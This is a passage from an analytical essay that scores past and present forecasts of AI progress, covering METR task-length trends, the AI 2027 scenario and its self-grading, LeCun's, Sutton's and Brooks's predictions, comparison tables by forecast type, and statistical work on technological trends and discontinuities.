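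Naam's gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. He estimated the METR figures from another index because METR hadn't measured those models, and some tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible. The 80% standard also makes the models look weaker than a 50% standard would. Still, according to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. METR had warned all along that its tasks were cleaner than most jobs. The trend forecasts did well on what they measured, but people who read them as forecasts about whole jobs went beyond the data.

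### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that deliberately goes beyond the data. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The scenario both extrapolates the current method and forecasts a jump, since it starts from language-model agents and has them accelerate their own development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the most likely single year for the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, but his median was already 2028. The other authors had later medians.

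In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete matched one trajectory from the group's model almost exactly, but grew at only two-thirds the pace of the trajectory the group had published, which contained an error.

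These forecasters gave themselves a poor mark for speed and published the individual results, which makes their self-grading less suspect than Kurzweil's 94%. The mark depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting all 15 equally gives 75%, because nearly half were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. By August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%.

An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than he had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January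 2030 for Lifland.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

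They then tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gave a date in 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, though employees may exaggerate. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's figure, the median was February 2027.

These methods provide weaker support than their number suggests, because most of them rely on reports from the same company over the same few months. METR's own range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3, and outsiders could read only a heavily redacted version of its report. The model assigned a probability of under 4% to what apparently happened, so it may need more than new inputs, and the group lists possible faults in it.

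The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may no longer hold. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from late November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over safety concerns and that OpenAI had joined calls for a slower pace. If companies do slow down and 2027 passes without such an AI, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

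### LeCun's case for a successor

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, including the type of network that AlexNet used. He led AI research at Meta for years, then left to found AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised about $1 billion to build "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. Like Marcus in 2022, he considers language models useful but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

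His first argument is about data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November, gives his arithmetic. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is 60 to 90 terabytes and close to all the public text on the internet. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

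16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as a language model has from text. LeCun concludes that no system trained only on text will reach human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people know about objects, causes and space.

The number of bytes is a crude measure. Most of what the eye sends is almost identical from one moment to the next, and people born blind develop normal intelligence with far less input. LeCun could reply that they still have touch and movement, which text does not provide. A bigger problem is that his forecast covers only models trained on text alone. Developers already train leading models on images too, so those models could reach human level without contradicting him.

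His second argument, from talks in 2023, is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong beyond recovery, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. He called such models "doomed" and said that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

His alternative, which he set out in a 2022 paper, is to predict what will happen in the world, but not in full detail. A program that predicts every pixel of a video wastes effort on things like the movement of each leaf. In LeCun's design, an encoder f turns the current view x and a later view y into shorter lists of numbers. A second network g takes f(x) and a planned action a, and tries to predict f(y). Training reduces the error

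‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

while preventing the encoder from giving the same numbers for everything, which would make the error zero and the system useless. A robot could then test possible actions in its model and choose the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal.

The components of LeCun's design are neural networks trained by backpropagation. If the design replaces language models, it will be a new paradigm under a narrow definition of the term but still deep learning under a broad one.

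AMI Labs has not yet shown that its approach will beat language models. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted in October 2026. They found that a small, well-trained model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That supports LeCun's view that size is not all that matters, but a robot that can tidy a kitchen would need much more than a good internal picture of the world.

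### LeCun's claims that have come due

In a January 2022 podcast, LeCun gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows the object will move too, but he believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023, although most of its training text was older than the podcast. LeCun was wrong about what models could infer from text, and the mistake matters because he had chosen this example to show their limit.

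METR's measurements test LeCun's argument about errors. A task that takes a person hours usually requires a model to write many thousands of tokens, yet within about two years models went from failing at such tasks to often completing them. LeCun's formula assumes that a mistake is permanent, but reasoning models notice many of their mistakes and try again. He could fairly call the training of reasoning models the redesign he asked for on the fine count, but on the broad count they are the same kind of network, still producing one token after another.

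His predictions about the physical world have held up much better. He often pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without practice, while no robot on sale could. In October 2025 he said that the companies building humanoid robots had no idea how to make them clever enough to be useful. In late 2026, household robots still can't reliably do chores such as clearing a table, although AI now solves mathematics problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

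Driving is a less clear case. Waymo's taxis operate without a driver, but Brooks describes how some blocked junctions when much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025. The cars handled more than 7,000 unlit traffic lights, but so many requested human confirmation of what they had detected that staff fell behind and the taxis had to wait.

In January 2025 LeCun made his clearest dated forecast, that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use language models of the current type as the central part of an AI system. So far, the leading companies have instead been building agents around language models.

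### Sutton and Brooks

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, also calls language models a dead end, but for a different reason. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Someone who predicts what will happen can learn from being wrong. He said a language model can't check its answers this way while people use it, because it has no goal in the world to judge them against. He wants systems that act, see the results and keep learning throughout their lives, as animals do. He thought that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

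Sutton's well-known 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Supporters of language models often cite it. Sutton thinks language models may be the next methods to lose in this way, because they depend on text that people wrote, and systems that learn from experience could overtake them.

Patel objected that developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience, as they had for the mathematics olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a machine can compute the consequences, whereas it has to learn how the empirical world works. If reinforcement learning on top of pretraining counts as learning from experience, part of the successor Sutton predicted already existed when he spoke. He was asking for more than that, but he gave no date or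 test, so his forecast will be hard to score.

Rodney Brooks published *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* in spring 2025, to run until 1 January 2036. Three of them concern AI methods or robots:

- The dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking humanoids will be unsafe near people unless somebody invents new mechanical systems.
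- Researchers will try artificial neurons very different from today's, which still add up weighted inputs much as the perceptron did, but no clear winner will emerge.
- Companies will surround language models with other mechanisms to keep them within limits, and will compete over those mechanisms.

Brooks is sceptical of current AI, but he doesn't expect it to be replaced quickly. If he is right, forecasters can safely assume that neural networks will stay roughly as they are for another decade. LeCun could also be right, since his world models use the same artificial neurons. Brooks's forecast about language models is so vague that almost any safety filter might satisfy it. His forecast about robot hands needs a definition of "pathetic", and a fair test would be whether a robot on general sale can do unfamiliar household tasks with its hands about as reliably as an adult.

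### Results that would count for each side

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 becomes about 400 hours a year later. At the old doubling time of seven months, it becomes about 130. A result below 130 hours would be evidence that the trend had broken, provided METR could still measure it. Useful designs for AI tests, or work that meets Epoch AI's standard for employees, would be better evidence, because the trend forecasts covered those tasks least.

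The strongest evidence for LeCun's view would be a robot that learned household work mainly from video and its own actions, and clearly outperformed robots controlled by adapted language models. If the adapted language models worked better instead, he would have been right that robots would be slow to arrive but wrong about what would make them work. If robots were still poor in 2030 and companies still built everything else around language models, his forecast that progress would stall would hold for robots, but his forecast of a successor would fail. A system that kept improving through its own experience after release and overtook models that learned from human text first would support Sutton's view.

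### Scores

The broad and fine counts agree unless the entry gives both. For test scores and revenue, the error is the forecast minus the result.

| Forecast and date | Kind | Outcome | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, 2025: 1.1 on RE-Bench | Trend | 1.13 | −0.03 | None given for the median |
| AI Digest survey, 2025: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | Trend | 80.9% | +7.1 points | None given for the median |
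| AI Digest survey, 2025: 62% on Cybench | Trend | 82% | −20 points | None given for the median |
| AI Digest survey, 2025: 60% on OSWorld | Trend | 72.6% | −12.6 points | None given for the median |
| AI Digest survey, 2025: 40% on FrontierMath | Trend | 40.7% | −0.7 points | None given for the median |
| AI Digest survey, 2025: revenue of $16 billion | Trend | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion | Wrong: growth sped up |
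| AI Digest survey, 2025: OpenAI raises three risk ratings | Not stated | It raised all three | Average Brier score 0.26 | None given for the median |
| METR, March 2025: many month-long software tasks by 2030, if the trend carries over to real work | Trend | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Makers of Think Fast, 2026: seven minutes without written reasoning by 2028 | Trend | Probably passed in 2026 | About +1 year or more | None given |
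| *AI 2027*, 2025: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Method | 74.5% | +10.5 points | None given |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: OpenAI's revenue rate reaches $18 billion in 2025 | Trend | About $20 billion | −$2 billion | None given |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: AI research takes off in 2027 | Method and jump | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Kokotajlo's model, August 2026: under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | Resource | Happened, if METR's estimate is right | Brier score above 0.92 if so | Unresolved |
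| AI Futures Project, November 2026: AI can replace human AI researchers in 2027, without a slowdown | Trend and jump | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026: 35–65% for AI that beats top experts before 2028, without a slowdown | Trend and jump | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| LeCun, 2022: text can't teach a model that objects move with a table | Stall | GPT-4 could answer in 2023 | Wrong | Wrong: text implied more than he thought |
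| LeCun, 2022: learned world models will lead to human-level AI | Successor | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| LeCun, 2023: long answers can't be reliable without a major redesign | Stall | Models complete tasks that take people hours | Wrong on the broad count; partly right on the fine count | Wrong: models can correct mistakes |
| LeCun, January 2025: language models no longer central by 2030 | Stall and successor | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
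| LeCun, October 2025: humanoid makers can't yet make useful robots | Stall | No reliable household robot by late 2026 | Right so far | Unresolved |
| LeCun, November 2026: text alone never gives human-level AI | Stall | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Sutton, 2025: learning from experience overtakes language models | Successor | Unresolved | No date given | Unresolved |
| Brooks, 2025: robot hands stay far behind human ones beyond 2036 | Stall | Unresolved | Right so far | Unresolved |
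| Brooks, 2025: no clear winner among new kinds of artificial neuron by 2036 | Stall, for successors | Unresolved | Right so far | Unresolved |
| Brooks, 2025: other mechanisms keep language models within limits | Method | Unresolved | Too vague to score yet | Unresolved |

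## The scores compared across all cases

The scoring tables for the eight cases contain 127 entries. Of these, 21 concern questions that are still open, and 12 concern things such as hardware, revenue and adoption rather than what AI can do, including Kurzweil's statements about 2009, with their 42%. Another 11 come from people who didn't say how they reached their answer, and six have no clear result. The other 77 are forecasts of AI ability that have a result and belong to one of the six kinds.

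The entries use different units, so to compare them, each is marked right or wrong. A dated forecast counts as right if its error was less than half the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast can miss by almost five years and still count. A forecast of a test score counts as right if it was within five points, and a probability counts as right if its Brier score is below 0.25, the score for answering 50%. Undated forecasts keep the verdict from their own case. These limits are arbitrary, but moderate changes make little difference. Allowing ten points on test scores would change one verdict, and allowing 15 would change four.

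This table uses the broad count, which treats all deep learning as one paradigm.

| Kind | Right | Partly right, or open | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (13) | Ng on one-second tasks; Gwern on larger models; Christiano on AI looking much the same for five years | Hinton on radiology; Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb | Simon and Newell on chess and on theorems; Simon on all work; Minsky in 1967; Fifth Generation planners; Lenat and Feigenbaum on reading and on breadth of knowledge; *AI 2027* on SWE-bench |
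| Trend (16) | Kurzweil on chess; Hypermind on altered images and on videos; Steinhardt; AI Digest survey on RE-Bench and on FrontierMath | None | Bostrom on Go; Hanson's method for language; Hypermind on MATH (twice) and on MMLU; Christiano on olympiad gold; AI Digest survey on SWE-bench, Cybench and OSWorld; Think Fast |
| Resource (7) | Lenat and Feigenbaum on speed in chess; Kaplan and colleagues on loss; OpenAI on GPT-4's loss and on its coding | None | Moravec on 2010; Hsu and colleagues on ratings; Kokotajlo's model in August 2026, if METR's estimate is right |
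| Stall (27) | Dreyfus on symbolic programs; Minsky and Schank on expert systems; Brooks on symbolic robots; Levy; Christiano on the hardest olympiad problem; Chollet on the second ARC test. Right so far: Frey and Osborne on handling objects; Brooks on robot hands (twice) and on new artificial neurons; LeCun on humanoids | Lenat on word statistics; creators of MATH | Dreyfus on digital computers; Minsky and Papert; Lenat and Feigenbaum on neural networks; Hofstadter; Hut; Frey and Osborne on rules and on creative work; Brooks on GPT-3; Nostalgebraist; Marcus on scaling limits; Yudkowsky on the GPT design; Chollet on the first ARC test; LeCun on the table and on long answers |
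| Successor (9) | Neural-network researchers of 1986 | Shannon; Minsky and Schank; Marcus on hybrids. Open: Brooks on the "next big thing" | Dreyfus on non-digital machines; Brooks on layered behaviours; Hofstadter; Chollet on program search |
| Jump (5) | None | None | Good (three times); Yudkowsky in 1999 and on olympiad gold |

Extrapolations were right 13 times out of 36. Forecasts of a stall, successor or jump were right 7 times out of 41, or 12 times if another five that are right so far stay right. Extrapolation has a small lead, but the lead doesn't hold in every test.

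### Horizon and starting ability

| Years ahead | Extrapolations | Stall, successor and jump forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 7 of 15 right | 1 of 2 right |
| Over 3, up to 10 | 2 of 9 right, 1 partly | 2 of 4 right, 1 open |
| Over 10 | 0 of 6 right | 0 of 8 right, 3 right so far |
| No date | 4 of 6 right, 1 partly | 4 of 27 right, 2 right so far, 5 partly |

Thirty of the 36 forecasts that extrapolated the current method included a date, compared with nine of the 36 that predicted a stall or a successor. Even a correct stall forecast is hard to use without a date, because readers can't tell whether to plan for the stall this year.

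None of the six forecasts that extrapolated more than ten years ahead was right, but five of them date from before 1990, so the table can't separate the effect of a long horizon from that of an immature field. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes similar problems with old forecasts on many subjects. Most were vague, few forecasters stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline for comparison. It also discusses Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose accuracy fell towards chance over three to five years, but by less than summaries of the study suggest.

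The direction of the errors changed over time. All eight dated extrapolations from before 1990 that missed predicted progress too early. Of the 12 that missed after 2012, ten underestimated the pace of progress and two overestimated it. Simon, Minsky and Lenat had no measured scores to extend, so they relied on how promising their own method looked. The later forecasters mostly had scores but extended them too cautiously while developers were adding both computing power and new techniques. A forecaster who responded to the early failures by pushing every date back would have done worse after 2012.

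Extrapolation also did better where AI could already do a little of the task. By a rough classification, 28 of the 36 extrapolations started from some ability, and 13 of those 28 were right. The other eight started from almost none, such as forecasts of a computer that could hold a conversation or learn mainly by reading, and none of the eight was right. This supports half of Erdil's claim that extrapolation is the better guide only for tasks AI can already do tolerably. But seven of the eight also looked ten or more years ahead and were made before 1990, so it is impossible to tell whether they failed because of the low starting ability, the long horizon or the early date.

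The cases give mixed support to the other half of Erdil's claim, that reasoning from a task's difficulty works better when AI can't do the task at all. Frey and Osborne's doubts about creative work and LeCun's about objects on a table turned out to be wrong, but doubts about robot hands and the hardest olympiad problem turned out to be right.

### Stalls and successors

The accuracy of the stall forecasts differed sharply by method. Dreyfus, Minsky and Schank, and Brooks correctly predicted that hand-written rules and symbols would stall. Nine forecasts that neural networks would stall were wrong, from Minsky and Papert's in 1969 to LeCun's in 2023. The correct forecasts about neural networks stalling were narrow, such as Chollet's that one model would do badly on one new test.

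The 27 stall forecasts are much weaker evidence than 27 independent forecasts would be, because many of them repeat the same two predictions, that rule-based systems would fail and that neural networks would fail. If neural networks reach a limit in 2028, a dozen sceptics will look more accurate at once, although a warning from 1969 that gave no date would deserve little credit.

Predicting a stall was also much easier than predicting what came next. Dreyfus and Brooks chose the wrong successors to rules, and Minsky and Schank didn't name one. Seven of the nine successor forecasts named or described a method, but only the undated 1986 forecast for neural networks was right on the broad count.

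A similar pattern appears outside AI. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose in four years between 2001 and 2005. The editors consulted leading experts and picked ten technologies a year. By about 2015, only four of the 40 had yearly sales above $10 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million. Eight technologies that the magazine never chose, including smartphones and cloud computing, had passed $10 billion. Sales are a harsh test for young technologies, and Funk found these eight by looking back through the business press. But he scored all 40 picks, so the low success rate doesn't come from selecting only the failures.

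### The broad and fine counts

The fine count, which splits deep learning into three paradigms, changes six verdicts, all on forecasts made since 2018. The scores for trend, resource and jump forecasts stay the same.

| Kind | Broad count | Fine count |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 3 right, 2 partly, 8 wrong | 2 right, 3 partly, 8 wrong |
| Stall | 6 right, 5 right so far, 2 partly, 14 wrong | 7 right, 5 right so far, 3 partly, 11 wrong, 1 open |
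| Successor | 1 right, 3 partly, 4 wrong, 1 open | 2 right, 4 partly, 3 wrong |

Every change favours the people who predicted a break. Chollet's doubt about language models on ARC now counts as right, because it took a reasoning model to prove him wrong, and Brooks's unnamed "next big thing" counts as having arrived on time. The 1986 forecast for neural networks gets slightly weaker, since language also needed pretraining. Extrapolations are then right 12 times out of 36 (33%). The other forecasts are right nine times out of 41, or 14 times (34%) if those that are right so far are included. The claim that extrapolation has the better overall record therefore depends on the broad count.

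On both counts, no extrapolation more than ten years ahead was right, most misses since 2012 predicted slower progress than occurred, and no jump forecast succeeded. Naming the successor is also hard on both counts. The fine count adds one fully correct successor forecast, but Brooks, who made it, didn't name a method.

### Forecasts that people remember

People remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or that came from somebody famous, which could badly distort the comparison. Without Simon's and Minsky's forecasts, the number of wrong forecasts that extended the current method drops from eight to four, while the number of right ones stays at three.

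Correct doubts are probably the easiest forecasts to forget. Each of the eight failed method extrapolations must have had doubters, most of whom never wrote anything down. Adding just one unrecorded doubter for each would raise the number of correct stall forecasts from 6 to 14, equal to the number of wrong ones. Unrecorded believers would need to be counted too, since many researchers ignored the 14 mistaken stall forecasts and kept working on the method. With so many views unrecorded on both sides, the ratio of right to wrong stall forecasts is weak evidence of how good sceptics are in general.

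Contests and surveys avoid this problem because the organisers choose the questions in advance and publish all the answers. Ten of the trend forecasts come from the Hypermind contest and the AI Digest survey. Four were right, five were too slow and one was too fast, so the finding that recent forecasts were too slow doesn't depend on choosing famous ones. There is no equivalent set of forecasts about stalls or successors, such as a 1985 survey asking several hundred researchers which method would replace expert systems.

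Larger collections of predictions are of limited help. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. They reduced each dated prediction to a single year and found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled "non-expert". Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions.

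Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of the spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, not whether the person making it was an expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Of those by researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54% put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

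So the groups differ, at least in optimism. People who expect general AI soon may be more likely to work on it, which would explain part of the gap. The corrected figures still don't show who forecast better, because most of the predicted dates hadn't passed. After the correction, every group except the last still tended to say "about twenty years".

The dates in the collection also mainly reflect what a few social circles believed. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a version of it and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by futurists who knew each other from 1990s mailing lists, and 23 by people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who assembled the original collection worked with MIRI, an AI safety institute that Yudkowsky, one of those futurists, had co-founded. Muehlhauser suspects that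 searchers with different contacts would have found different forecasts.

### Jumps and trends in other technologies

The five jump forecasts are too few to show how often jumps happen. AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve trends (32%) had at least one jump that was worth more than a century of earlier progress and clearly broke the previous pattern. The researchers had sought out trends likely to contain jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. AlexNet, which many people remember as a sudden break, was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend in its contest, though that trend was based on only two years of results.

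A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would reduce the share to 8%.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that on average 14% of the progress in AI Impacts' trends came from the large, clear jumps. She also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the growth rate. Of the 15 trends with sharp changes in growth rate, 14 had at least one that coincided with a jump. For example, after a new class of superconductors appeared in 1986 and 1987, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should not expect the old rate to return.

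Some of these jumps were predictable from a trend that few people were watching. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as the best ocean liners but couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. By the time one crossed non-stop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record speed for a crossing jumped, and somebody who followed only ships would have missed the years of improvement in aeroplanes' speed and range that led to it.

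For ordinary extrapolation there are proper statistical tests. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, pretended to stand at many past dates and forecast the costs of 53 technologies from the data available then. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by a steady amount μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured against the size of a typical shock, is

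(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate over time, and the τ² term comes from small errors in the estimated trend. With five years of data, the typical error at ten years is five times the error at one year. With 20 years of data instead of five, the ten-year error is about half as large.

Dividing the error by μ converts it to years. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year on this scale, with shocks of about 0.24, so a ten-year forecast from five years of data would typically miss by about four years. Solar panel costs fell by only 0.10 a year, with shocks of 0.15, and the same forecast would miss by almost 12 years. It is far easier to predict when a trend will reach a given level if the trend is fast and steady than if it is slow and noisy, which may help explain why Kurzweil's chess forecast worked so well.

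Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs showed no significant improvement. Their results therefore apply only to technologies whose costs have already been found to be improving. Because the results concern costs, they support the step in a forecast like Moravec's from past computing prices to future ones, but not the step from computing power to intelligence.

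The choice of formula seems to matter less than one might expect. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies and found that the best was Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total amount produced so far. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law beat simple exponential extrapolation only slightly. Both methods usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

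### Do new methods keep the curve rising?

One explanation for the record is that each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, but a new one takes over in time to keep the field improving. Together, these S-shaped curves can look like one steady climb. Sceptics would then be right that each method levels off but wrong to conclude that the field will too, as Ben was in the invented translation example.

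The same idea explains why people call the end of a curve too early or too late. If a method's ability f follows a standard S-curve with ceiling L, it grows at the rate

r × (1 − f/L)

where r is its initial growth rate. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%, which is easy to miss in noisy data. Someone who looks at the curve alone can hardly tell whether the ceiling is near or far away.

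Go fits the explanation well. Programs had stopped improving with hand-written scoring rules, started improving again when they used random trial games, and improved further with neural networks. Reasoning models likewise arrived just as people were saying that the gains from pretraining were shrinking.

Language fits this explanation badly, because expert systems had stalled by about 1990 and programs that could converse well came some thirty years later. The explanation doesn't predict how long such a gap will last, which is what a forecaster needs to know. It also benefits from hindsight, because people draw the long smooth curve only for abilities where a successor turned up, and they don't draw one for household robots.

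Outside AI, the successor to a current technology often fails to appear or does something different. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler pointed to the accelerating speed of travel, from about 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, and invited readers to expect the trend to continue. Airliners today are no faster than they were in 1970. Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) predicted from the falling price of phone lines that homes would have many of them by 2005, but mobile phones and broadband soon made extra lines pointless. The physicist Michio Kaku made the opposite mistake in *Visions* (1997), expecting computers based on light, molecules or DNA to make silicon microprocessors obsolete by 2020.

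The scores also conflict with the simplest version of the explanation, in which the new method merely keeps the old trend going. Several of the worst errors in trend forecasts came when a new technique arrived, as with Go in 2016, MATH in 2022 and the olympiad in 2025. In all three cases, the forecast was too slow because the new method sped up progress. This is closer to Grace's observation that the growth rate itself changes, so a forecaster who extends the old trend can be wrong even if the new method arrives on time.

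### Effort and insight

The other explanation distinguishes predictable "grind" from unpredictable "insight". Armstrong and Sotala thought people could forecast steady effort partly because they get plenty of feedback on how long projects take. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians seldom guess when somebody will prove such a conjecture, and AI seemed even harder to predict because nobody could say which ideas were missing.

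On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

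This weakens the distinction Armstrong and Sotala drew between effort and insight. It doesn't refute their claim that it was hard to predict when such a proof would come, since none of the forecasts in the eight cases gave a date for it. But OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, only two months earlier, and two such results so close together look more like the effect of better AI than like luck. If more computing power can produce new ideas in mathematics, the rate at which they arrive may follow a measurable trend, even if nobody can tell which problem will be solved next.

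Human insight still contributed to the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had been interested in the problem since he was a student. He began in an easier mathematical setting, then steered the work towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. More computing power might not have been enough without his guidance.

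The distinction between extending the current method and predicting a new one explains some of the scores. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was very accurate, and it was almost entirely a matter of effort, a larger version of something the company had already done many times. Steinhardt's forecasts improved after a year in which he could check his earlier ones. Eight of the nine successor forecasts had no date, as we would expect if new ideas are hard to schedule.

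The distinction between extending the current method and finding a new one is much less useful in advance than in hindsight, because forecasters often misjudge which a problem needs, even when they know the field as well as anyone. Lenat and Feigenbaum treated common sense as mostly a matter of effort, while Minsky and Schank waited for new ideas when an old training method mainly needed more examples and faster chips.

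## What the record implies for AI systems unlike today's

Forecasters often can't tell in advance whether a problem needs more effort or a new idea, so a method that works in either case would help. Erdil proposed one in March 2025. If AI can already do a task tolerably, forecasters extend the trend in its scores. If AI can't do the task at all, they estimate what the human brain needs to do it and when developers will be able to supply as much.

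Erdil uses a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu to show what goes wrong when people extend present abilities too far. Language models could help with tasks that make up about 20% of American wages, and Acemoglu assumed that companies would find it worth automating 23% of those, a share borrowed from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6%. If labour costs on these tasks fall by 30% and labour is half of their total cost, the tasks become 15% cheaper, or about 18% more productive. Multiplying 4.6% by 18% gives a gain of 0.8% for the whole economy (Acemoglu's own figure was 0.7% over ten years). Erdil accepts this as an estimate of what better language models would do. But AI could gain new abilities within ten years, and the calculation includes nothing for them.

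### Erdil's estimate from the brain

For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil lists four things that should be enough to match a person:

- A computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly his estimate for the brain.
- 10²⁴ operations for training, which is that speed kept up for a billion seconds, or about 30 years.
- As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.
- A learning algorithm as good as the brain's. It should be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to contain it, and finding it should take far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, because physics limits how much useful computation evolution could have done.

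Erdil thought developers already had the first three for most tasks, so only the algorithm was missing. He had no way of knowing how much searching it would take to find, and assumed that every tenfold increase in the total computation spent was equally likely to be the one that succeeded. If developers have spent 10ˢ operations so far and the total grows by g factors of ten, the chance of success is

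P = g / (45 − s)

He expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, so g is 3. The chance is then 3/15, or 20%, if s is 30, and 16% if s is 26, the low end of his range. He halved the 20% in case the model was wrong, to get a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought the real figure was higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing power than a brain has.

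The calculation avoids one weakness of Moravec's and Kurzweil's because its formula doesn't include the brain's speed. That speed matters only for checking that developers can afford the hardware, so a tenfold error in estimating it would probably change little.

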